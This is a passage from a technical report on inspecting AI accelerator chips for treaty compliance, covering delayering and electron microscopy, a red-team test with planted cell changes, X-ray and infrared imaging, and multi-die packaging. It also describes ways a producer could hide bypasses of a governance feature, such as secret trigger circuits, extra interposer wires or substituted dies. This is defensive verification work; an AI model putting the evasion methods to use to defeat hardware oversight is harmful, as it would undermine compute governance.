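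The layers have to come off evenly. *Homogenous Delayering*, a talk on one laboratory's work with chips down to 7 nanometres, gives layer thicknesses of some ten nanometres and says that removing them evenly across several millimetres is a challenge. An H100 is about 30 millimetres across, so if a layer is 30 nanometres thick, a slope of one part in a million would expose one layer at the left edge of the chip and the next layer at the right.

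A scanning electron microscope then sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and measures the electrons that come back from each point. Electrons that bounce back show metal clearly against insulation, while slower ones knocked out of the surface reveal the fine surface detail of transistor gates. The microscope covers only a small area at a time, so it takes a grid of overlapping images. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) report grids of up to 1,000 images in *CRESS*. Software matches the overlaps to build one mosaic for each layer, then lines up the mosaics so that every via, a vertical connection between layers, meets the right wires above and below.

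### A test with forty planted changes

If the inspector has the layout file that the producer committed to, software can compare the image with what the file specifies at each position. Most of a chip's logic consists of standard cells, which are predesigned gates and storage elements that designers reuse throughout the chip. Filler cells occupy the gaps between them.

Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this comparison on four real chips. They couldn't alter chips that a foundry had already made, so a "red team" made ten changes at random positions in each chip's design file. Each chip then had four logic cells where its file showed filler, and six logic cells that differed from the ones in the file. A "blue team" had to find these differences without knowing what or where they were.

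The blue team milled and etched the back of each chip until the lowest layer, which contains the cells, was visible. After imaging it, they corrected a slight distortion in the mosaic and cut out the patch of image belonging to each cell. Where the file showed filler, their software looked for the bright spots of vias, which logic cells have. Where the file named a logic cell, the software compared the patch with another cell of the same name. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

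| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Microscope time | Changes found | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. This is encouraging for an inspector worried about secret triggers, because a circuit that recognises a 128-bit number needs about 200 gates. If a foundry put them where the layout has filler, the software could expose the circuit by detecting any one of them. The same circuit would contribute only one part in 100 million to a measurement of total power.

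However, the images covered only the layer with the cells. A foundry could change only the wiring and leave every cell as the layout shows it. An inspector would therefore need to image the wiring layers too, and this experiment didn't measure how many changes would be missed there. Comparing the images with the layout also can't reveal a bypass in the layout itself, which Puschner and colleagues assumed was trustworthy.

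A treaty laboratory could use the red team's method. Before each inspection, a separate group could make secret changes to a copy of the accelerator's layout and give that copy to the analysts. The share of changes the analysts found would help the laboratory estimate its test sensitivity, the probability that a test flags a non-compliant chip. The estimate would apply to the actual process and equipment, and nobody would have to manufacture non-compliant chips.

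### Better results from the same images

Puschner and colleagues released their images and design files, and in March 2026 Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, a team that included three of the original researchers, reported better results from them in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. The original software used the first example of each cell type as its template, so a speck of dirt on that example could spoil many comparisons. The 2026 team instead lined up 50 examples of each type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. Their software then compared each cell on the chip with these patterns and flagged it if another type's pattern fitted better than that of the type named in the layout.

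This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. It raised 30 false flags on the 90-nanometre chip, 16 on the 40-nanometre chip and 91 on the 28-nanometre chip. On the 65-nanometre chip it raised more than 5,000, because it misclassified bright blemishes as vias. The older method had found every change on that chip with only six false flags, so a laboratory should have both available.

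The method missed none of the 24 replaced cells, but that is a small test. A method that misses 12% of replaced cells would still have about a one in twenty chance of finding all 24. Dorschel and colleagues also used a published dataset whose planted changes were no longer secret, so a new blind test would be stronger evidence.

They also found that some cells with different functions look alike in such images. They recommend leaving those cells out of the design, which added 0.013% to the chip's area in a 28-nanometre test. An inspector could ask for this while the two sides are agreeing on the reference design. Examining each foundry's cell library once is enough, because the result applies to every chip made from it.

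### Sorting real changes from false flags

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the blue team raised 500 false flags in more than 1.5 million standard cells, or about one in 3,000. At that rate, one of Petrie's security blocks, with roughly 9,000 gates, would produce three false flags, and ten thousand blocks would produce 30,000. An analyst who took a minute to judge each flag would need 500 hours to get through them. A whole accelerator with 20 billion gates would produce nearly seven million false flags and occupy one analyst for more than fifty years.

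The rate is uncertain. The table's cell counts add up to 3.4 million, apparently because they include filler cells, and using that total would halve the rate. The 28-nanometre chip also produced about 23 times as many false flags per cell as the 65-nanometre one.

Repeated blocks make the 30,000 flags much easier to deal with. Software can cut out all 10,000 copies, line them up and count how often it has flagged each of the 9,000 cell positions. If the flags fall at random, each position will have about three. If the producer altered the master drawing, one position might have close to 10,000. Some positions will also have high counts because the software regularly misreads a certain type of cell, but an analyst has to check each such position only once. The software can also average the copies into one much cleaner image and compare that with the layout. (If the chip mixes several block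 designs or layouts, each needs its own group.)

An inspector could still mistake a change to a single block for a speck of dust, but can check the same block on a second chip. If false flags are random, a given cell has a one in nine million chance of being falsely flagged on both chips, so this would happen to only about ten of the 90 million cells in the blocks. The check works only for changes that are on both chips, and only some false flags are random. Puschner and colleagues attribute 161 of theirs to debris or dust. Many of the rest probably came from poor contrast or similar-looking cells, which could cause the same error on every chip. Cleaner rooms and better microscopes should reduce both kinds of false flag.

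### Recovering the circuit without a layout

The inspector may have no layout to compare with, because the producer refuses to hand it over or because nobody knows who made the chip. The laboratory then has to work out the netlist from the images alone.

Software first labels the wires, vias and transistor gates in each mosaic. Older programs rely mainly on brightness, while newer ones use neural networks. Karadağ and colleagues note that a network trained on one chip often does badly on another because shapes, materials and microscope settings differ. Labelled images are scarce, so some researchers generate artificial training images from layout files. After labelling the shapes, the software identifies each cell by comparing it with a library or by working out how its transistors connect. It then follows the wires from cell to cell to produce a graph whose nodes are gates and whose edges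 are the connections between them.

At this point the analyst has billions of unnamed gates. Hepp and colleagues describe how researchers group them into modules, identify the clock and reset signals, trace the buses that carry data, and recover the control logic. If the inspector has an agreed netlist but no layout, a logic equivalence check can replace much of this work by comparing the recovered netlist with the agreed one.

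Equivalence checks need a nearly perfect netlist, however. An accelerator with 20 billion gates and three connections per gate has 60 billion connections, so one error per million would leave 60,000 of them wrong. These errors may not show up in the usual accuracy scores, which count pixels. A program might label 99.99% of pixels correctly and still join two wires where a speck of residue lies between them. A better measure counts the errors that change the circuit, but Karadağ and colleagues say that few researchers have adopted it. They expect people to keep correcting the software's output by hand and say that perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

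Researchers who tried to repeat published work could reproduce the main results from only seven of 30 released sets of tools, images or other materials, mostly because the other sets were missing files. Inspectors should therefore treat the layout file as close to essential for a large chip, and the treaty should give them access to it.

### Changes in doping

Ordinary images show shapes, so they can miss a change in doping, the implanted atoms that determine how a transistor behaves.

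Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, showed that microscopes can detect changes in a chip's doping, which researchers had assumed was impossible. They examined a chip made for the experiment using passive voltage contrast, a technique for analyzing faulty chips. The microscope's beam leaves electric charge on the surface, and the charge drains away differently depending on the doping underneath, so the two main types of doped silicon differ in brightness. The effect appeared with both an electron microscope and an ion beam.

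Doping contrast is also visible in real products. *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* includes an image of AMD's Opteron server processor that shows it across an area 0.8 millimetres square. DiBattista and colleagues examined the doped regions of their 10-nanometre chips in this way before the gas removed the remaining silicon.

The technique needs a very clean surface. According to *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026), gas molecules stick to a sample when someone carries it through the air from the milling machine to the microscope. Putting both tools in one system avoids this. Even so, Dorschel and colleagues expect uniform images like these across a whole die to be extremely costly, requiring more preparation, microscope time and destroyed chips. The Opteron image covers less than a thousandth of the area of an H100. These studies distinguished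 one type of doping from the other, which is easier than measuring a small change in the amount of doping.

An inspector could reserve the technique for the governance feature and the circuits it controls, and check the rest with electrical tests. Scan patterns have a good chance of revealing a gate that altered doping has stopped from switching.

### Accelerators at 5, 3 and 2 nanometres

The four chips that Puschner and colleagues studied were all far smaller and coarser than an accelerator. The H100 belongs to the 5-nanometre generation, and newer chips use processes called 3 and 2 nanometres. These names are only labels. The tightest wires in the three generations are roughly 15, 12 and 10 nanometres wide, with gaps of about the same size between them.

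The table roughly estimates the microscope time for a chip of 800 square millimetres. It assumes three pixels across the narrowest wire, 10 million pixels per second from each electron beam, and 20 layers that need the finest detail. The upper wires are much wider and take less time to image.

| Process | Pixel size | Pixels per layer | One layer with one beam | Twenty layers with 100 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
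| 5 nm | 5 nm | 32 trillion | 37 days | 7 days |
| 3 nm | 4 nm | 50 trillion | 58 days | 12 days |
| 2 nm | 3.3 nm | 72 trillion | 83 days | 17 days |

These times leave out moving the chip, refocusing, overlapping the images and scanning slowly enough to reduce noise, which add a lot of time in practice. The blue team's microscope took 36 hours to cover 0.96 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip, and at that speed a single layer of an accelerator would take 3.4 years. At one byte per pixel, images of twenty layers would take up 640 terabytes with 5-nanometre pixels and 1,440 terabytes with 2-nanometre pixels.

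Karadağ and colleagues say the equipment for preparing and imaging chips costs several million dollars. If a suitable microscope cost $5 million and ran 300 days a year for five years, each day would cost about $3,300. At the ideal times in the table, microscope use would cost roughly $25,000 per chip at 5 nanometres and $56,000 at 2 nanometres, about as much as the accelerator being destroyed. Delayering, analysts and failed attempts would add to this cost.

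It is harder to establish whether laboratories can do this on the newest chips. *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions* (2022) describes Germany's RESEC project, which aimed to develop a complete reverse-engineering process for chips at 40 nanometres and below. Only four of the papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed dealt with transistors with fins, which foundries introduced at about 22 nanometres and still use at 5. None dealt with the gate-all-around transistors that replace them at 2 nanometres. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes.

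That conclusion rests on published research, and the most capable laboratories publish little. The review says these methods are used in practice mainly in national security and supply-chain work. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart for customers, says in *New Lab Investments Bringing us to the Future of Reverse Engineering* that it has bought a microscope to help it image chips at 3 nanometres and expects to be able to delayer them as well. But imaging part of a 3-nanometre chip well enough for a customer is much easier than finding every deviation in 20 billion gates. Fully comparing a 5-nanometre accelerator looks like a large engineering project built on methods that work at 10 and 28 nanometres. There is hardly any public evidence about chips at 2 nanometres.

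The newest chips may also be harder to image from the back. Some processes, such as Intel's 18A, run the power wires behind the transistors, so a laboratory has to get through those wires before it can see the cells.

### Working in parallel

Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to speed up the work, and an inspector could combine them. The laboratory could use a separate copy of the chip for each layer, take each copy down to a different depth and image them all at once. It could also process several samples of the same layer together, since it needs several anyway to remove noise. Finally, it could divide each layer among many electron beams, or perhaps cut the chip into pieces for several microscopes. Some mask writers already have 260,000 beams, though a laboratory can't simply use one as a microscope. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these methods would need more equipment and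 destroy more chips.

Using a different chip for each layer also gives weaker evidence if the chips aren't all the same. Suppose a foundry has altered one layer on a tenth of its chips, and the inspector takes apart 20 chips chosen at random. If the laboratory images all 20 layers on every chip, the chance that at least one altered layer is among the images is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the laboratory images only one layer per chip, it images the layer that might be altered on just one chip, and the chance of finding an alteration falls to 10%. The quick method is therefore good for checking a design that every chip shares. To find a minority of altered chips, the laboratory has to image whole chips, and the number it needs depends on how many altered chips the inspector is willing to miss. Dividing a layer among several beams does not reduce the chance of finding them.

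### Imaging only the feature

Baker and colleagues' other proposal is to scan only certain components, such as a known security module. They also suggest imaging the memory that holds the first firmware a chip runs, because malicious firmware could return false information about itself when queried over a cable.

This would save a great deal of time for Petrie's blocks, which take up about 0.5% of the chip, or 4 square millimetres. One beam at the ideal speed could cover them in about four and a half hours per layer at 5 nanometres. It is also possible to delayer just a small area. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which makes electron microscopes, shows an advanced logic chip where its equipment exposed an area 200 micrometres square. But the blocks are scattered, and an area that size would contain one about half the time. Checking all 10,000 would still mean delayering nearly the whole chip.

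If the match is good, the inspector could conclude that the blocks are present and unaltered. But the images would leave out the other 99.5% of the chip, where a wire could keep an adder on regardless of what its block decided, or a second set of multipliers could run without any blocks. The inspector could check for such a wire by tracing the connections from each block to the adder or switch it controls, but this would only cover those connections. The extra multipliers could be anywhere, so the inspector would have to check the whole chip for them.

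As a compromise, the inspector could image the blocks on every sampled chip, plus a different 1% of the remaining area each time. After 100 chips, the inspector would have seen the whole design, at a small fraction of the cost of imaging 100 complete chips. As with the separate layers, this would reveal a bypass that every chip shares but would probably miss one that only a few chips have.

A separate guarantee processor, as in the flexHEG design, would make complete imaging more practical. If the processor measured 10 square millimetres and was made at 28 nanometres, the blue team's microscope would need about 16 days to image each layer, and ten such microscopes would need less than two days. Researchers have also already tested the method on chips of that generation.

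## X-ray and infrared imaging that leaves the chip usable

Taking a chip apart destroys it, so the inspector has to infer the contents of the chips in data centres from a sample. A microscope that could see through a chip without harming it would let the inspector check a particular chip and then use it. This would help most where a few chips matter a lot, such as the processors that two rival states would use to check each other's computations.

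Levi and Aeppli (2022) turned to X-rays to look for hidden kill switches without grinding chips away, because X-rays travel much further through a chip than electrons do. In 2025, some people still argued that no non-destructive technique could image a leading-edge chip.

### An image without a lens

A hospital CT scanner takes X-ray pictures from many angles, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional image. The same idea works on chips, but no X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show the smallest wires, so a technique called ptychography uses computation instead of a lens to form the image.

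The microscope shines a narrow beam of coherent X-rays, whose waves are all in step, through one spot on the chip. The wires scatter the waves, which interfere with one another and form a pattern of bright and dark patches on a detector. The detector records the brightness of each patch but not the wave's phase, or position in its cycle, so many different circuits could produce the same pattern. The stage therefore moves the chip by less than the beam's width and the detector records another pattern, repeating this across the whole area.

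Software then starts with a guessed image, calculates the patterns it would produce, and corrects the image wherever they differ from the recorded ones. Because the spots overlap, each wire must be consistent with several patterns, which rules out nearly all the wrong images. The resulting phase image shows how much each point of the chip delayed the waves. Metal and insulation delay them by different amounts, so the wires stand out.

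All the layers overlap in this image. To separate them, the microscope turns the chip slightly and repeats the scan, often more than a thousand times. Software then combines the phase images into a three-dimensional reconstruction, which lets an analyst view any layer without removing the ones above it.

In ordinary tomography, the chip turns about an axis perpendicular to the beam. Because the chip is flat, the beam would have to pass through it edge-on at some angles, crossing far too much material, so researchers cut out a tiny pillar and scan that instead. Holler and Guizar-Sicairos acknowledge in *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging* that this preparation is destructive, even though the X-ray measurement isn't.

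Laminography avoids the cutting by tilting the rotation axis. *LamNI* (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, 2020) describes an instrument with an angle of 61 degrees between the axis and the beam, so the beam crosses the same thickness of chip throughout the rotation. However, the scan never covers some directions, which makes the reconstruction blurrier from top to bottom than from side to side.

### The best images so far

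The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland has produced most of the leading results. In 2017, its researchers imaged a pillar 10 micrometres wide from an Intel processor at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. Two years later they tried laminography on a chip made with a 16-nanometre process. *Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) reports that a coarse scan of an area 300 micrometres square took 30 hours. A finer scan of a circle 40 micrometres across took 60 hours and reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometres.

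They also compared part of one of the two lowest metal layers with the layout file, and the connections matched. When they put a false wiring pattern into the file, their software found the mismatch. This is promising for an inspector, but the test covered a small part of one layer, and they reported no error rates.

By 2024, the group had found that a slight wobble in the X-ray beam was blurring its images. Tomas Aidukas and colleagues took many very short exposures at each spot, sorted them by the beam's position and added up the ones that matched. This improved the resolution to 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors in a chip made with a 7-nanometre process. Collecting the data took 40 hours (Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, 2024). The sample was again a pillar, less than 5 micrometres wide, which the researchers had cut out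 with an ion beam (Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*).

All of these images required a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator the size of a large building. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing an alternative that fits in a laboratory. An electron microscope's beam hits a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip, and the platinum gives off X-rays from a spot about 100 nanometres wide. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), Fonseca, Levine and colleagues imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip this way in just over ten hours. The same region had taken about 240 hours with their previous detector. The new images had a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres, which is several times too coarse to show an AI accelerator's finest wires.

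### How long a whole accelerator would take

An accelerator die has an area of about 800 square millimetres. The last column shows how long one instrument would need to cover it at the rate of each demonstration:

| Demonstration | Resolution | Area covered | Time | Whole accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss laminography, coarse scan | 500 nm | 90,000 µm² | 30 hours | 30 years |
| NIST laboratory instrument | 75–80 nm | about 360 µm² | 10 hours | 2,500 years |
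| Swiss laminography, fine scan | 18.9 nm | 1,257 µm² | 60 hours | 4,400 years |
| Swiss tomography of a pillar | 4 nm | under 20 µm² | 40 hours | over 180,000 years |

Brighter X-rays would make imaging much faster. Physics Today reports that an upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron could in theory cut the 40-hour measurement to one hour, which would reduce the last figure to about 4,600 years. Holler and colleagues think better sources and optics could eventually deliver 10,000 times as much useful light. They predict a microscope could then image a square millimetre at 50 nanometres in less than 30 hours. At that rate, imaging an AI accelerator would take up to 2.7 years. The image would still blur together the lowest wires, which are about 15 nanometres wide in the 5-nanometre generation.

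Scanning speed depends on how fast the stage moves as well as how bright the beam is. The fine laminography scan needed 2,872 phase images, each built from 485 exposures, according to the supplement to *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2019). That is 1.4 million exposures, and the stage had to move before nearly every one. If each move took 40 milliseconds, about what the instrument needs, the moves alone would take 15 of the scan's 60 hours. At that speed, scanning a whole accelerator would take about 1,100 years even with an infinitely bright beam. The instrument also can't yet scan a whole accelerator, because it covers at most 12 by 12 millimetres.

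Software can reduce the number of angles a scan needs. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, trained a neural network on part of a chip and used it to reconstruct another part from 29 angles instead of 349. This cut the combined scanning and computing time from 68 hours to 38 minutes, but a whole accelerator would still take about 140 years. The network also fills in missing information with patterns typical of chips, so it might replace a trojan with what is usually there. Inspectors should test such a method on planted changes before relying on it.

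IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics) that aimed to image every layer of an advanced chip within weeks. X-ray methods still looked far from that goal in September 2025, when Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that these methods lacked the throughput for large-scale chip inspection. They plan to speed up scans by taking advantage of chips' flat layers.

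Small areas are much more practical to scan. Each of Petrie's security blocks would occupy about 400 square micrometres, so one 60-hour scan could cover a whole block and some surrounding circuitry. Ten blocks would take 25 days. A separate guarantee processor of 10 square millimetres would take less than two weeks at the rate Holler and colleagues predict, although on a 28-nanometre process its finest wires would be about as narrow as the blur in the image.

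The inspector would also need a more complete reference than the designer's file. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023), in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, compared an earlier NIST image with the design file. The file lacked the image's most prominent features, small metal squares that the foundry adds to keep each layer even during polishing. The reconstruction also wrongly merged some neighbouring vias, which in an inspection would look like an added connection.

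### Does the chip survive?

For the laminography scan, the researchers polished the silicon behind the circuits down to 20 micrometres. A 300-millimetre silicon wafer starts out about 775 micrometres thick. The X-rays they used can get through roughly 100 micrometres of chip, and a 61-degree tilt makes the beam's path about twice the chip's thickness, so an inspector would have to thin each die to around 50 micrometres. Memory makers already thin the dies they stack this much, which suggests that a thinned chip can still work. But an accelerator die that thin would be fragile and harder to cool.

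The package would also block the beam, so the scan would have to happen before assembly. NIST went further in preparing its chip, removing the upper wiring and leaving only six layers of the circuit, so the chip could not have been used afterward.

Radiation may be a bigger problem. Levine and colleagues note that the number of X-rays needed to image a given volume rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution:

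X-rays needed ∝ 1 ÷ resolution⁴

Improving the resolution from 18.9 to 5 nanometres would take about 200 times as many X-rays. Holler and colleagues discuss radiation damage mainly as a limit on resolution, and say that software can correct for small deformations during a scan. But a transistor would probably malfunction at a lower dose than the one that blurs its image. X-rays leave trapped charge in a transistor's insulation, which can make it leak current or switch at the wrong voltage long before any wire moves. A simple experiment would be to run a full set of electrical tests on a chip before and after a fine scan. Until someone does this on a modern processor, an inspector shouldn't promise to return a chip in working order.

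Unlike delayering, an X-ray scan leaves the chip in one piece, even if it no longer works. If the two sides disagree about a suspicious wire, they can scan it again or examine that part of the chip with an electron microscope. Jason Abt of TechInsights told the journal Engineering that the method would be especially useful when samples are rare, such as when checking a handful of specially made chips for trojans.

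Someone would have to take the chips to a synchrotron. IEEE Spectrum's *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs* quotes an expert who doubts that chip factories will ever have their own synchrotrons, though it is possible to rent time on one. Someone could swap a chip during the trip, so the inspector would have to guard it all the way there and back.

X-rays have shown the transistors in a piece of a 7-nanometre chip, so the pessimists' claim is too broad for imaging in general. It does hold for an inspector who must leave the chip usable. The X-ray image, which had 4-nanometre resolution, came from a pillar cut out of the chip. The scan of an uncut chip was too coarse to show the newest wires and covered less than two millionths of an accelerator's area. Dorschel and colleagues wrote more carefully in March 2026 that non-destructive methods so far either need a synchrotron or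 have limited resolution.

### Looking through the back with infrared light

Infrared light can already show the layout of a whole working chip, though not its individual gates. Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths of 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, which ordinary camera sensors can still faintly detect. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) removed the infrared-blocking filter from a digital camera and shone infrared LEDs at the back of a chip that was still on its circuit board. The light passed through the silicon and bounced off the lowest metal wires back to the camera.

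Huang wanted people to be able to check their own devices, because if the test is done on a similar chip or at a distant laboratory, someone could swap in a different chip. Huang's method needs a package that exposes the back of the silicon. Accelerators are generally mounted face down, with their backs towards the heat sink, so an inspector could photograph them before the heat sink goes on.

Huang's sharpest image has pixels 1.13 micrometres wide, close to the limit for this light. It shows memory arrays, input and output circuits, and differences in texture between areas of logic. A logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip is only about 0.8 micrometres tall, so even there the gates blur together. On an accelerator with 80 billion transistors, each pixel would cover around 30 gates. One security block would cover about 18 by 18 pixels. A 200-gate circuit that detects a secret number would fill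 about seven pixels if the producer packed it tightly, but a careful producer would spread it out.

Infrared pictures are better suited to finding large changes. A second set of multipliers that ran without security blocks would take up a lot of space, and an inspector could look for it by comparing the picture with the agreed layout. A 24-megapixel camera would cover an accelerator in about 26 pictures, or perhaps 40 with overlaps, so photographing every chip in a run might be practical. Software could then flag any chip that looked different from the rest. However, Huang's examples were a touchscreen controller and a 55-nanometre processor, so a treaty laboratory would have to measure how well the method works on a 5-nanometre chip.

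Huang proposes combining the images with self-tests. A producer can cheat a self-test by adding a circuit that supplies the right answers, but if the test depends on enough of the chip's earlier activity, that circuit has to store enough data to make it visible in the images. Huang estimates that a few bits of stored data would be enough at 28 nanometres and that smaller processes would need more.

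### Laser probing and wires on the back

Infrared lasers can also show which parts of a chip are active. In laser probing, an engineer focuses the beam through the back of a running chip and measures the reflection, which changes very slightly as a transistor switches. If the chip repeats the same task at a known rate, the engineer can sweep the beam across it and map everything that switches at that rate. Factories use this method to find faults. The equipment costs far more than a modified camera. Huang mentions a laser-scanning system, priced at roughly a million dollars, that other researchers used to image a chip through its back.

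An inspector could feed changing numbers to an accelerator that has no licence and look for multipliers that are still switching. This would work even on multipliers that the producer had left off the scan chains. But a dormant bypass doesn't switch, so it wouldn't appear on the map. The laser spot is also at least a couple of hundred nanometres wide, which makes it hard to tell neighbouring gates apart on the newest chips. And because the heat sink has to come off, the inspector could run the accelerator only slowly or one part at a time.

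Both infrared methods require that there be only silicon behind the transistors. That is true of the 5- and 3-nanometre processes that TSMC uses for current accelerators, but not of processes with power wires on the back, such as Intel's 18A. Those wires reflect the light before it reaches the transistors, and the signal wires block the view from the front. An inspector could remove the power wires, but the chip would stop working. X-rays can pass through the wires, so X-ray imaging may be the only way to see the transistors in these chips without taking the chips apart.

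## Inspecting packages with several dies

The H100 does its computing on one die, but newer accelerators divide the work among several. AMD's white paper on its Instinct MI455X, a 2026 accelerator with 320 billion transistors, lists eight compute dies, two fabric dies that hold cache memory and route data, two input/output dies and twelve 36-gigabyte stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If each stack consists of twelve memory dies on top of a logic die, the package contains 168 pieces of silicon, plus any in the wiring that connects them.

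Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* reports that the MI455X has four compute dies on top of each fabric die. TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging connects the fabric dies to each other and to the input/output dies, and connects each fabric die to six memory stacks. CoWoS-L uses an interposer, a thin layer of wiring beneath the dies, with small silicon bridges embedded where neighbouring dies need many connections. Nvidia's Rubin has a simpler layout, with two compute dies that are each about as large as a lithography machine can print.

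AMD attaches the compute dies by hybrid bonding, which needs no solder. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the factory polishes two surfaces of copper pads set in glass-like insulation until they are almost perfectly flat, activates them with plasma and presses them together. The insulation sticks first, and heating then fuses the copper. Pads can be 10 micrometres apart or, in the paper's finest example, 1.6 micrometres, which allows about 390,000 connections per square millimetre. No gap remains between the dies for an inspector to look into, and separating them would probably damage them.

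### Where the feature sits

In a package like the MI455X, the governance feature need not be on the compute dies. Each compute die exchanges data only with the fabric die beneath it, so security blocks on the fabric die could cut the compute die off from memory and the network. The compute die could then work only on what it already held, and its main local stores hold only 12 megabytes.

This could make inspection easier, because the inspector would have to rule out a bypass on the fabric dies but could largely treat the compute dies as black boxes, as with a separate guarantee processor. The fabric dies are also easier to image, because AMD makes them on a 3-nanometre process and the compute dies on a 2-nanometre process.

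The feature could also go in the logic dies at the base of the memory stacks, where Petrie suggests hiding some blocks. Memory makers can customise these dies in the newest generation, HBM4, according to TechSpot's *Next-gen Nvidia Rubin prototypes begin testing*. But a base die controls only its own stack. If the assembly plant fitted ordinary memory in two of the twelve positions, the accelerator would have 72 gigabytes of memory that no licence controlled, nearly as much as an H100 has in total.

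Putting the feature on one type of die also makes substitution cheaper. A producer could make every compute die to the approved design and swap only the fabric dies, which would take 20,000 substitutes for 10,000 accelerators. A fabric die made with one altered mask would have the same size and pads as the approved one, so it would fit without any other change.

Wiring in the interposer could also bypass the feature. Suppose the governance feature is on an input/output die and checks everything sent to the network. If the fabric die has spare pads that carry the same data, a few extra wires in the interposer could connect those pads directly to the package's outer contacts. An ordinary interposer has no transistors, so it can't create a signal, but it can connect any two pads. The inspector therefore needs a list of every pad on every die, including spare and test pads, and should use the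 netlist to trace what each pad can send or receive.

*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and Chacon, 2026) surveys designs in which a trusted foundry builds monitoring circuits into the interposer. These circuits check messages between dies and enforce limits on memory access without any change to the dies. A governance feature could work the same way. However, an interposer must reach under every die, and adding transistors to such a large piece of silicon makes a defect more likely.

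Dies from several companies also create a legal problem, because the company that sells the accelerator may not have a reference design for every die. Shayan, Basu and Karri (2020) point out in *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* that a company buying finished dies cannot see the design stages at which engineers normally guard against trojans. A treaty should therefore require each die's producer to provide a reference design.

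### What bonding hides

The inspector has the best access before assembly, and each step takes some of it away:

| Stage | What the inspector can see and reach | What the next step hides |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dies | Test pads and both faces of the silicon | The pads and the top of the fabric die |
| Fabric die carrying its compute dies | The contacts underneath and the backs of the compute dies | The contacts underneath |
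| Bare interposer | The wiring and both ends of every connection | The upper ends, beneath the dies |
| Finished package | The outer contacts and any test port that is still open | The backs of the upper dies, beneath a heat sink |

Producers already test dies before bonding, because one bad die can ruin an expensive package. At the same station, an inspector could run the licence tests on the die that carries the feature and take some dies away for destructive imaging. Destroying a compute die at this stage costs much less than destroying a finished accelerator with twelve memory stacks.

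Once the dies are bonded, a laboratory has to grind away the compute dies to image the fabric die. Infrared light passes through the silicon of a compute die but not through its metal layers, so it can't replace grinding.

A bare interposer is much easier to image than a die. According to Woychik and colleagues, its wires are typically 2 micrometres wide, or 1 micrometre at the finest, in up to eight layers. An optical microscope can show wires of that size, but the upper layers obscure the lower ones, so the inspector should photograph each layer before the factory adds the next. If each pixel covers a width of 0.3 micrometres, a 24-megapixel camera would need about 1,200 pictures to cover one layer of an interposer 50 millimetres square. Those pictures would contain about a thousandth of the pixels needed for a single fine layer of an H100-sized die. The silicon bridges may have narrower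 wires and need an electron microscope, but they are small.

### Testing dies through other dies

In a finished stack, test signals can reach an upper die only through the dies below it. IEEE (2020) published Standard 1838, which defines a common route for these signals through stacked dies. The standard covers tests of the circuits inside each die and of the connections between dies, before stacking, on partial stacks and after packaging.

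Siemens' *Efficient and effective DFT for 3D stacked die* (2022) describes the parts. Each die has a primary port, which is essentially a JTAG port. It can also have secondary ports, each connected to another die's primary port, and a register that controls which of them are open. Cadence notes that a die can have several secondary ports if several stacks stand on it, so a fabric die could have one for each of its four compute dies. A ring of scan cells called a wrapper surrounds each die's circuits. The tester can check the wires between two neighbouring dies by driving signals from one die's wrapper and reading them in the other's. An optional parallel port carries larger amounts of data, such as scan patterns.

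A tester can check thousands of these wires in a few dozen rounds, using the same binary numbering that matches security blocks to adders. The programmable chips that Deric and Holcomb describe in their 2022 study of die-to-die links have up to 17,280 long wires through the interposer, so each wire's number has 15 digits and the test takes 30 rounds. A broken wire gives the same reading when the tester reverses a digit, while two swapped wires deliver each other's numbers. But the test covers only connections that have wrapper cells, so an extra wire between two undeclared pads would not affect the results.

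The producer could also build a lower die that responds in place of an upper one. Suppose the design calls for security blocks on the compute dies, but the producer leaves them out and puts one set on the fabric die. That set could respond for each of the four compute dies in turn. The inspector could expose this by extending the same-tick test for shared signature checkers to all four dies at once. Testing the dies while they are separate would give stronger evidence, because no other die could interfere.

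### Checking that the dies are the same ones

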